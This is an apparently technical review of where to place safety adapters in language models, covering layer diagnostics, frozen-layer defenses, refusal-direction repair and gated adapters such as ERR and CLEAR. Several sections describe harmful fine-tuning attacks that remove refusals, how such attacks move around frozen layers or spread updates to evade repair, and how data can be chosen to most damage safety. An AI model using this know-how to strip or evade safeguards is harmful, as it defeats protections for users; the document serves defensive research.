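On Gemma-2-2B, SAILS produced a safer model with adapters in four layers than with adapters in all 26, so a developer needs some way to choose the layers. Researchers have used four diagnostics. They compare a layer's hidden states on harmless and harmful prompts, strengthen or weaken the layer and count refusals, train a small classifier on its hidden states, or train adapters in different layers and compare the resulting models. Safety-relevant layers are the layers that a given diagnostic marks as most involved in recognizing or refusing harmful requests, so one model can have several different sets of them. (Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer between papers may mean nothing.)

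### Comparing hidden states on harmless and harmful prompts

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model starts to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They put every request in a template that ends with the same words, so the last token's hidden state is the same for every request when it enters the first layer. Any later difference must have reached it through attention. After each layer, they compared the last token's hidden states for two requests by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

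The pairs came from 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, with 500 random draws for each kind of pair. If mixed pairs become less similar than harmless pairs, the model is separating the two groups. Cosine similarity is a poor scale for this, because a fall from 1.00 to 0.98 means a change of 11 degrees and a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 a change of about 1 degree. The researchers therefore also computed the average difference in angle at each layer $k$:

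$$\Delta_k = \text{average of}\ \big[\angle(n_k, m_k) - \angle(n_k, n'_k)\big]$$

Here $n_k$ and $n'_k$ are the hidden states for two harmless requests, and $m_k$ is the hidden state for a harmful one.

In four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the difference was close to zero in the first few layers, grew in the middle layers and then leveled off. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports this growing difference. Three of the four models had public versions from before safety training, and these showed no noticeable difference at any layer. Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the safety layers.

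A widening gap shows where in the model the representations of the two groups of prompts diverge. It doesn't show that refusals depend on this difference, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and vocabulary. The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence, because cosine similarity combines thousands of dimensions into one number, which can hide a clear difference along one of them.

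### From the gap to a block of layers

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use the comparison to decide where to put an adapter. At each layer $l$ they measure the similarity of harmless pairs, harmful pairs and mixed pairs. A simple version of their separation gap is

$$G_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_l^{\text{harmless}} + S_l^{\text{harmful}}\big) - S_l^{\text{mixed}}$$

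where each $S_l$ is an average cosine similarity. They train the block of adjacent layers in which the gap grows fastest. The block was layers 12–22 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 13–26 in Llama-2-13B-Chat and 15–23 in Gemma-7B-it, or about a third of the layers in each model.

An invented model with 12 layers shows how the rule works. A third of its layers is four.

| Layer | Similarity within groups | Similarity of mixed pairs | Gap | Growth |
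|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.37 | −0.01 |

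The gap grows by 0.30 across layers 5–8, compared with 0.25 across layers 4–7 and 0.28 across layers 6–9, so the rule selects layers 5–8. The gap is widest at layers 10 and 11, but these get no adapter because they receive a separation that earlier layers have already made.

Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce over-refusal. In plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states, harmful requests and risky-sounding harmless ones were separate at layer 13 but increasingly mixed in deeper layers. The plots have only two dimensions, so the groups may still be separable in the other 4,094. Their training method, GOAL, puts a rank-16 adapter in the chosen block and trains it on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 risky-sounding harmless ones.

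The gradients from refusal examples resemble one another closely, so they add up along a few directions and can pull risky-sounding requests toward refusal as well. GOAL finds the ten strongest of these directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them and $g$ is the gradient from a risky-sounding harmless request, GOAL trains on

$$\tilde{g} = g - Pg$$

The gradients that teach refusal stay as they are. A second loss pushes the final hidden states of harmful and risky-sounding requests apart.

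The table compares GOAL with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on similarly constructed data. The OR-Bench-Hard and CoCoNot columns show the percentage of risky-sounding but harmless requests that the model answers. The JailbreakBench and STL columns show safety scores, and STL is a collection of four safety tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Higher is better in every column.

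| Model and training | OR-Bench-Hard | CoCoNot | JailbreakBench | STL | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-7B-it**, original | 62.3 | 76.5 | 90 | 97.5 | 50.6 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.1 | 81.0 | 96 | 97.7 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| GOAL | 70.1 | 88.1 | 97 | 98.8 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat**, original | 26.5 | 72.0 | 96 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 42.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 88.1 | 96 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 40.2 |
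| GOAL | 77.0 | 90.2 | 96 | 98.6 | 46.8 | 41.4 |
| **Llama-2-13B-Chat**, original | 20.0 | 68.1 | 96 | 99.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0 | 85.0 | 97 | 99.8 | 53.6 | 46.9 |
| GOAL | 73.0 | 88.9 | 97 | 99.8 | 53.6 | 46.6 |

GOAL made the models much less likely to refuse harmless requests, and their safety scores stayed within about a point of the originals or improved. The largest loss on any of the four capability tests was 0.7 points. But these tests are weak evidence about the safety tax on reasoning, because ordinary fine-tuning also caused little loss on them and none of them requires long mathematical reasoning or code.

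### Strengthening or weakening a layer

Multiplying a layer's weights by 1.2 enlarges its correction to the hidden state, and multiplying by 0.8 shrinks it. If refusals then change, the layer affects refusal. The similarity comparison can't establish this. The factor has to stay close to 1, because larger changes make the whole model behave erratically.

Li, Yao and colleagues used this test to find the exact boundaries of their safety layers. Strengthening layers 7–12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by a factor of 1.2 lowered the number of harmful requests that the model was ready to answer from 29 to 9. Adding layer 6 left the number at 9, so this count couldn't settle where the block begins. They switched to counting refusals on 721 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs, which respond more strongly to small changes. For Llama-2-7b-chat, with a factor of 1.15, they first adjusted the end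 of the block and then its beginning:

| Strengthened layers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|
| None | 169 |
| 9–12 | 187 |
| 9–13 | 227 |
| 9–14 | 237 |
| 9–15 | 218 |
| 8–14 | 263 |
| 7–14 | 268 |
| 6–14 | 297 |
| 5–14 | 189 |

The count is highest for layers 6–14, so the researchers identified these as the model's safety layers. The same procedure gave layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6–11 in gemma-2b-it. For Phi-3-mini, they instead weakened layers and looked for the lowest count, which gave layers 11–15.

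They explain the drop at layer 5 by saying that strengthening an unrelated layer dilutes the influence of the others. This effect seems too weak to account for the loss of 108 refusals, since layers 6–14 are as strong as before and layer 5 is only 15% stronger. Layer 5 probably does affect refusal, either by working against it or by changing the input to later layers. If so, the block with the most refusals consists of the layers that push the model toward refusing, but doesn't include every layer that refusal depends on.

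Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, or LARF, scale one layer at a time. Let $c_l^{+}(\alpha)$ be the number of harmless requests that the model refuses when layer $l$ is stronger by a fraction $\alpha$, and $c_l^{-}(\alpha)$ the number when it is weaker by the same fraction. The layer's sensitivity is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

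Suppose a model refuses 160 requests when a layer is 10% stronger and 100 when it is 10% weaker. Dividing the difference of 60 by 0.1 gives 600. If the counts at 20% are 190 and 80, the same calculation gives 550. The layer's sensitivity is the larger result, 600. The most sensitive layer was layer 13 in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers tested only layer 11 and above because they relied on the earlier study's finding that the first layers don't distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, so their result can't confirm that finding. Their result also places the most sensitive layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct just past the end of the block of layers that Li, Yao and colleagues found in the same model, but the difference is small enough to come from how the layers are numbered or which test requests were chosen.

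To screen training data, LARF ranks ordinary examples by how much closer their hidden states at the sensitive layer are to harmful answers than to refusals. To check the choice of layer, the researchers repeated the ranking with every layer from 11 to 31 and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. The examples chosen using layer 13 did the most damage, raising the attack success rate on HarmBench from 9.5% to 35.5%, compared with 15% for random examples. This is good evidence that layer 13 is useful for reading the model's hidden states, but the researchers did not train an adapter there.

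Li, Yao and colleagues also left their safety layers untrained, freezing them while fine-tuning the rest of the model for other tasks. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, full fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share of harmful requests the model would answer from 5.8% to 44.4%. With layers 6–12 frozen, the share rose only to 9.6%, and the MMLU score was about the same. Freezing protected the model less when the data contained harmful examples. With 200 of them among 1,000 harmless ones, the share reached 68% in Llama-2-7b-chat and 79% in Phi-3-mini, even with the safety layers frozen.

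### Training a probe at each layer

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's hidden state $h$ and computes a score, $w \cdot h + b$. Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe works on new prompts, the layer contains information about which prompts are harmful, in a form that a simple gate could use. The model may not use this information when it refuses, though.

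Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of the difference in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained probes on instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples until they almost never refused. The old probes still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the probes' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.995 across six models. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

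Probes also worked on three models that had never had safety training, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the versions with safety training. Li, Yao and colleagues had taken the missing similarity gap in such models to mean that the models could not tell the two kinds of request apart. The probe results make that unlikely, although they come from partly different models. A probe needs only one useful direction, which it can find even in hidden states whose overall similarity barely differs. Some of the signal is vocabulary, since a classifier that saw only which words a prompt contained reached about 0.84.

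Fine-tuning also shifted the scores of all prompts together. AUROC stayed high because the order of the scores did not change, but the shift moved them past the old threshold. In 49 of 72 tests, that threshold classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly. A gate that uses hidden states could fail in the same way if a developer later fine-tunes the backbone.

### Training adapters in different layers

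None of these diagnostics measures what a change to a layer costs. Suppose that one unit of change in layer A adds 10 points of refusal and loses 4 points of mathematics, while one unit in layer B adds 6 points of refusal and loses 1. To gain 30 points of refusal, a developer needs three units in layer A, which costs 12 points of mathematics, or five units in layer B, which costs 5. A scaling test would mark layer A because refusals respond to it more strongly, yet layer B is the better place to train. (Real costs need not grow in proportion to the change, but the ranking can reverse in the same way.)

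The direct way to choose layers is to train an adapter in each candidate set and measure both safety and capability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained rank-one adapters in three different blocks of 16 layers (5–20, 17–32 and 25–40) of their 48-layer, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Adapters in the middle block matched adapters in all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA and scored slightly lower on the stricter versions of the two coding tests. The early and late blocks gave a noticeably worse balance of safety and reasoning.

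These blocks overlap. The middle and late blocks share layers 25–32, so the difference in their results must come from training layers 17–24 instead of 33–40. The experiment did not test the first four layers or the last eight on their own. It also used only one model, and each block's result comes from the best of ten checkpoints, which adds noise to the AIME scores.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran a similar comparison on the matrices inside a layer. In this model, the feed-forward block computes

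$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each number and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the hidden state to a longer vector, the gate projection $W_{\text{gate}}$ scales each entry of that vector, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ returns it to the original length. The gate projection belongs to the original model and has nothing to do with the learned gate of a gated adapter.

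An adapter on the up-projection alone was often as good as adapters on all three matrices, and better on the two coding tests. An adapter on the down-projection alone did noticeably worse. Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not settle why. One possibility is that the original gate projection still scales any change to the up-projection, so the change has little effect wherever the gate projection's output is near zero. A rank-one change to the down-projection is not scaled this way afterward and always moves the hidden state along the same line.

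Chen and colleagues compared blocks of layers with their own training method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The columns are the same as before.

| Trained layers | OR-Bench-Hard | CoCoNot | JailbreakBench | STL | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 1–11 | 61.9 | 80.0 | 96 | 99.2 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Middle, 12–22 | 77.0 | 90.2 | 96 | 98.6 | 46.8 | 41.4 |
| Late, 23–32 | 56.0 | 74.9 | 97 | 98.3 | 46.8 | 41.2 |
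| All, 1–32 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 97 | 99.4 | 46.8 | 41.0 |

Training the middle block was far better than training the early or late block at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Training all 32 layers did about as well as training the middle block. The four versions scored within about a point of each other on safety, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

In both studies, the middle layers beat the other blocks but gave no clear advantage over an adapter in every layer. The demonstrated benefit is an adapter about a third of the size. Neither experiment shows that leaving out the early and late layers protects reasoning. SAILS did gain from using fewer layers, but the gain was in safety.

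### Freezing the located layers against an attack

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether a developer can determine where to intervene by finding the layers behind refusal. They used six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. To simulate an attack, they fine-tuned each model with a rank-16 adapter on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

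To locate the damage, the researchers ran the original and the attacked model on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's hidden state with the original's, then ran the remaining layers from there. They did this at every token of the answer and repeated the test for different layers. Replacing the state at an early layer didn't restore refusals, because the later layers damaged it again. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned abruptly when the replacement was made at about layer 15 to 17, although the attack had also changed the weights in later layers.

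An obvious defense, then, is to freeze all layers up to that depth so that the attacker can't change them. The researchers froze these layers and ran the attack again with 100 harmful examples. The table gives the ranges over the three seeds, in percent. Llama-Guard-3-8B classified which answers were unsafe.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, with freeze | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe answers, with freeze |
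|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Refusals disappeared from all six models, but the freeze did reduce unsafe answers. Some of the attacked models' answers contained no standard refusal but were harmless or came with a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model brought almost none of this benefit.

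When the researchers repeated the replacement test on the newly attacked Llama model, refusals returned at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Because the attack couldn't change the old location, it had suppressed refusal in a different way, in the upper layers. Attacking only the bottom four layers cut refusals to between 0 and 32% on all six models, and attacking only the top four removed most refusals on five of them.

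Lee and colleagues also froze the blocks that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for their four models. After the attack, refusal rates were between 0 and 19%, and freezing the published block did not work clearly better than freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere on any of the models. The two studies agree more than Lee and colleagues' explanation suggests. They attribute the difference in results to the original study's training data, which they describe as ordinary or backdoor examples, but Li, Yao and colleagues had also tested mixtures containing harmful data, and their defense was already failing on those mixtures.

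Freezing helps when there is very little harmful data. Llama still refused after an attack with ten harmful examples, but not after one with 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, 74 to 92% of refusals remained and the adapter still learned its ordinary task. When 15% was harmful, only 8 to 14% of refusals remained. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use the method to protect against accidental contamination, but not against someone who controls the data.

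Looking for the damage in particular directions of the weight update, instead of particular layers, had the same problem. After a short attack on the attention matrices only, removing the update's two strongest singular directions restored refusals to 76–100% on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered 99% of the original refusal rate, but only 74% when the attacker's adapter covered all seven matrices in each layer, and 35% after eight passes over the data instead of three. It recovered none when the attacker deliberately spread the update over more directions.

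These experiments undermine the usual argument for putting a safety adapter in the middle layers. If changes confined to the top or bottom of a model can switch refusals off, then refusal depends on layers throughout the model, and a layer where it is easy to detect isn't necessarily the best place to change it. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result for factual knowledge, by Hase and others, in which the layer that causal tests linked to a fact was not the best layer for editing it. However, the experiments don't show that the middle layers are a bad place for a safety adapter, because they all remove refusals, while safety fine-tuning adds them.

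### Refusal can move after fine-tuning

A developer who has found the right layer may have to search again after the next round of training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) located the refusal direction in two instruction-tuned models and in versions that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Each layer supplies a candidate direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. The researchers considered only candidates that caused refusals when added to the model's activations on harmless prompts, and whose removal barely changed its predictions on harmless prompts. Among these, they chose the one whose removal suppressed refusals most.

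| Model | Fine-tuned for | Layer before | Layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Medicine | 14 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Law | 14 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Finance | 14 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Medicine | 31 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Finance | 31 | 31 |

The shifts in Llama are small, and neighboring layers may have had nearly equal scores. Gemma's shift of ten layers after medical training is harder to dismiss, but it is a single case, and the layer didn't move after financial training.

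The researchers' own method, SPECTRA, repairs a fine-tuned model without further training. It adds the original model's refusal direction $r$, scaled to length 1, to the output $h$ of a weight matrix:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\,r$$

$\Pi$ keeps the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts, so little should be added on harmless ones. In Gemma, the repair reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 36% to 0% after medical training and from 66% to 1% after financial training. It worked less well in Llama, where 43% of attacks still succeeded on the legal model. The largest drop on a general test was 5 points, for the financial Gemma model on yes-or-no reading questions. The capability tests did not cover mathematics or coding.

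To choose the layer for the repair, they compared the refusal direction's old and new locations in the medical Llama model, using a simpler version of the repair without $\Pi$. GCG attacks succeeded 31% of the time before the repair. Adding the original refusal direction at layer 14, the old location, lowered this to 20%, and adding it at layer 13, the new one, lowered it to 4%. Fine-tuning had weakened the signal along the refusal direction at layer 13 by about a quarter. The repair worked better there even though almost all of that loss came from earlier layers, which passed on a weaker signal, and not from changes to layer 13's own weights.

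## How a gate controls a safety adapter

An always-on adapter applies the same update to every request, even when it is restricted to a few layers. A gated adapter adds a second small network, the gate, which computes a score for each request from the model's hidden states. The score sets the adapter's strength. A request for bomb-making instructions should get the full safety update, and a question about train tickets should get little or none.

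### The equation

Let $x$ be the input to a frozen weight matrix $W$, and $y$ the output after the adapter has added its contribution:

$$y = Wx + (g + \epsilon)\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

- $g$ is the gate score, a number from 0 to 1.
- $\epsilon$ is the safety floor, a small minimum strength at which the adapter acts even when the gate score is zero. In a design without a floor, $\epsilon = 0$.

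The other symbols mean the same as in an ordinary low-rank adapter. With no floor, the equation describes an always-on adapter when $g = 1$ and reduces to the backbone's output $Wx$ when $g = 0$.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose the adapter has rank 1 and $\alpha/r = 1$, with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

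The backbone alone gives $Wx = (2, 3)$. In the adapter, $A$ compresses $x$ to the single number $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$, and $B$ expands that number to $(-4, 2)$. The gate determines how much of $(-4, 2)$ reaches the output.

| Gate score | Output without a floor | Output with a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | (1.96, 3.02) |
| 0.2 | (1.2, 3.4) | (1.16, 3.42) |
| 1 | (−2, 5) | (−2.04, 5.02) |

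As the gate score rises, the output moves in a straight line away from the backbone's answer. But for the input $(1, -2)$, $A$ gives $2 - 2 = 0$, so the output is $(2, -1)$ at every gate score. An adapter can therefore leave the backbone's output unchanged either because the gate is closed or because the input has no component along the directions in $A$. The rank-one adapters of Xue and Mirzasoleiman had no gate, so only the second reason applied to them.

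The adapter's effect is proportional to the gate score only within a single matrix. Later layers are not linear, and changes in many layers combine, so a gate score of 0.2 doesn't mean a fifth as many refusals. A score of 0.2 isn't necessarily weak either, because only the product of the gate score and $BA$ affects the output, and doubling $BA$ while halving the score leaves the output unchanged. If harmful requests score about 0.4 during training, the adapter will grow until 0.4 is enough to produce a safe answer, and a harmless request that scores 0.2 will then get the adapter at half its usual strength. The adapter has little effect on a harmless request only if the request's score is low compared with the scores of harmful ones.

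Gating also adds computation at inference. Unlike an always-on adapter, a gated one can't be merged into $W$, because its strength varies between requests. Each adapted matrix therefore needs two extra multiplications by thin matrices.

### ERR and its two kinds of answer

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) designed a gated adapter to defend against harmful requests framed as moral dilemmas. They call the method Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR) and its architecture Layer-Stratified Harm-Gated LoRA.

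Refusing every moral dilemma would stop such requests, but it would also turn away philosophy students and doctors with difficult decisions to make. ERR therefore trains the model to give two kinds of answer. In Engage mode, the model gives practical help, for example to a clinic manager who has to divide one nurse's time between two patients. In Explain mode, used when acting on a practical answer would cause harm, it analyzes the ethical question without giving steps that someone could follow. Unlike most of the methods described so far, which teach the model to refuse harmful requests, ERR teaches it to keep discussing them.

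The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which both have 32 layers, and number the layers from 0 to 31. A request passes through the model as follows:

1. Layers 0–12 run exactly as in the backbone.
2. The gate takes the hidden state after layer 12, rescales it to a standard range, and feeds it to a small network that ends in a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is $g$.
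3. Layers 13–15 run unchanged.
4. Layers 16–31, the upper half of the model, run with adapters of rank 16 at strength $g + 0.01$.

Because the gate comes before all the adapters, the score is ready in time and the model needs only one pass over the request.

The floor of 0.01 is meant to preserve some protection when the gate misses a harmful request. But at $g = 0$ the adapter has only about 1% of its strength at $g = 1$, which is unlikely to turn a harmful answer into a safe one if training has fitted the adapter to work at full strength. Chua and colleagues report no comparison with a floor of zero. The floor also means that the adapter is never entirely off, even for harmless requests.

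### The evidence for ERR's choice of layers

Chua and colleagues chose the layers by examining how the two backbones process moral dilemmas. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell direct harmful requests from harmless ones, then measured how many dilemmas each probe marked as harmful. In Llama, the harm signal for harmful dilemmas was strong in the early layers but weakened in the middle layers, while the signal for direct harmful requests persisted.

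They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to estimate roughly which words the model would produce if it stopped there. The researchers added up the probabilities of words such as "Sorry" and "cannot." For harmful dilemmas, this refusal probability rose briefly in Llama and then stayed low in layers 16–30, but for direct requests it stayed high throughout.

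The design follows from these two observations. The gate is at layer 12, before the signal fades, and the adapters cover the layers where refusal would otherwise be suppressed. The argument is plausible for Llama, but three other results in the paper fit it less well.

In Mistral, the probes detected nearly all dilemmas through layer 8, but detection fell sharply between layers 10 and 12 and was near zero by layer 15. The researchers used the same settings for both models, so Mistral's gate is at the end of this drop instead of before it. The gate's position may matter less than the probe results suggest, because the probes were trained only on direct requests, whereas the gate trains on dilemmas and could find a difference that the probes had no chance to learn. But if so, the drop in detection is also weaker evidence that the gate has to come early.

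Chua and colleagues trained harm detectors on different layers of Llama and tested them on four kinds of jailbreak absent from the gate's training data. Detectors trained on layers 20–24 had detection scores of 0.62 to 0.77, while those trained on early layers scored only 0.09 to 0.20. On this evidence, the best place for the gate is well above layer 12. However, a gate at layer 20 could only control adapters in later layers unless the model processed the request twice. Layer 12 is a compromise between good detection and early intervention, although the researchers present the result as support for their design.

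The early signal may also have little to do with harm. According to the paper's heading for the finding, models detect the framing but not the underlying harm. If early probes also classify harmless dilemmas as harmful, they are responding to the dilemma format, and a gate at that depth could make the same mistake.

The paper does not compare complete models with the gate or the adapters in different layers. The studies that did compare trained adapters favored the middle layers over the late ones, but ERR's adapters cover only part of the middle third of the layers and all of the last third. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that developers would need to repeat the diagnosis for each new architecture.

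### Training ERR's gate and then its adapters

The training data come from five public collections of harmful prompts, including HarmBench, and from 1,500 ordinary instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the reasoning and target answers for both. Training on text written by a Llama model could reduce the safety tax on the Llama backbone for a reason unrelated to the gate, as Huang and colleagues suspected of SafeChain and the DeepSeek model. StrongREJECT supplies the test prompts for ERR's attack success rates. The paper reserves it for testing in one passage but lists it as a source of training scenarios in another. If the training and test prompts overlap, the success rates look better than they should.

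Training has two stages. In the first, only the gate learns, for three passes over the data. Each request has the label $v = 1$ if it calls for Explain mode and $v = 0$ otherwise. The loss is

$$L_{\text{gate}} = \text{average of } \ell(g, v)\ +\ \lambda \cdot \text{average of } g \text{ over harmless requests}$$

where the classification loss $\ell$ is $-\log g$ for a harmful request and $-\log(1-g)$ for a harmless one. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which charges the gate for every bit that it opens on harmless requests. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

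For a harmless request with a score of 0.2, the classification loss is 0.22 and the penalty is 0.02, so the classification loss contributes most to closing the gate. Neither term can push the score all the way to zero, because a sigmoid's output is always positive.

In the second stage, the gate stays fixed while the adapters are trained for five passes over harmful and harmless examples. Chua and colleagues separate the stages because, they argue, joint training could result in a gate that stays shut, which would avoid the loss that the safety update causes.

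The gradient of the adapter's weights shows why such a collapse could sustain itself. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = (g+\epsilon)\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\delta\,(Ax)^{\top}$$

The adapter's gradient is proportional to $g$, the gate value that sets the adapter's strength. If an untrained adapter makes some answers worse early on, training reduces the loss by lowering $g$. This also shrinks the adapter's gradient, so the adapter improves too slowly to become useful and the gate tends to stay closed. With a floor of 0.01 on $g$, the gradient is about 100 times smaller when the gate is closed than when it is open. The argument is sound, but the paper reports no run in which the gate and adapter were trained together and the gate collapsed this way.

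The same factor limits what ERR's adapters can learn from harmless examples. A harmless request with a score near zero contributes about a hundredth of the gradient it would contribute with the gate open, so it hardly affects the adapters. A harmless request that the gate wrongly scores at 0.8 contributes nearly the full gradient. Since the target for these requests is a practical, helpful answer, harmless examples mainly teach the adapters to answer helpfully when the gate wrongly applies them at high strength.

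### Two versions of ERR's update

The paper describes the adapter in two ways that don't match. Its equation changes a weight matrix, as in standard LoRA. Its training algorithm instead adds the update to the hidden state of each layer $l$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (g+\epsilon)\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_l A_l h$$

Both versions reduce to the backbone when $g + \epsilon = 0$, but otherwise they can behave differently. An adapter that changes a query projection affects the hidden state only through attention, while one that adds to the hidden state changes it directly, along at most 16 directions per layer.

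The number of trainable parameters also depends on the version. One rank-16 adapter per hidden state in Llama has $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ parameters, or 2.1 million over 16 layers. Adapters on all seven weight matrices in those layers would have 21 million. The equation does not specify which matrices get an adapter. Chua and colleagues have released their code, which should show what the experiments used. Until someone checks the code, it is unsafe to assume that ERR's results are for a standard LoRA adapter with a gate added.

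### CLEAR and its single score per request

CLEAR (Continuous Latent Adapter Routing) targets harmful requests in general, and its gate has no safety floor. The gate averages hidden states from three layers in the middle and upper parts of the model, combines all the prompt's tokens into one vector, and passes this vector through a two-layer network that ends in a sigmoid.

In an experiment whose scores match those of the Gemma backbone, a gate that used layers 12, 16 and 20 led to higher accuracy on GSM8K than one that used only layer 16, but also to slightly more over-refusal. A larger transformer gate brought no consistent improvement.

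Pooling the tokens could make a short harmful passage in a long prompt hard for the gate to detect. If the pooling is a plain average, a harmful sentence of 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt supplies only 1% of the vectors. Later tokens can also carry information about that sentence through attention, but the gate would have to detect that weaker signal.

The gate's inner layer is one eighth as wide as the backbone's hidden state. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gate maps 4,096 numbers to 512 and then to one, using about 2.1 million parameters. *CLEAR* gives the gate's size as 664,129 parameters, which is correct for the narrower Gemma-2-2B-it but not for Llama. Both gates are far smaller than Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model with 8 billion parameters, though this comparison leaves out the backbone, which computes the hidden states the gate needs.

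The adapter has rank 8 and $\alpha = 16$, and it covers the query and value projections. Its 3.41 million parameters in Llama match the count for those two matrices in all 32 layers, so CLEAR does not restrict the adapter to safety-relevant layers. The gate computes a single score from the prompt for all the adapted matrices, and that score stays fixed throughout the answer. The adapter's strength therefore can't increase if a prompt looks harmless but the answer becomes harmful.

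### How CLEAR trains the gate

CLEAR trains the gate and the adapter together on WildJailbreak, using 128,781 safe and 132,778 unsafe examples. The dataset has four types of prompt: plain harmless requests, plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The gate's classification loss has the same form as ERR's, except that it gives more weight to the two jailbreak-style types because they are easier to confuse. Without this weighting, the gate could reach a low average loss on the plain prompts and still treat an unusual writing style as a sign of harm.

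A correct classification isn't enough for a gate that sets a continuous strength. Suppose that a harmful prompt scores 0.8 and a harmless one 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, both are on the right side, yet the adapter still acts on the harmless prompt at 30% of its full strength. CLEAR therefore adds a loss for each pair of an unsafe prompt $u$ and a safe prompt $s$ in the same batch:

$$L_{\text{pair}}(u,s) = \max\{0,\ m - (g_u - g_s)\}$$

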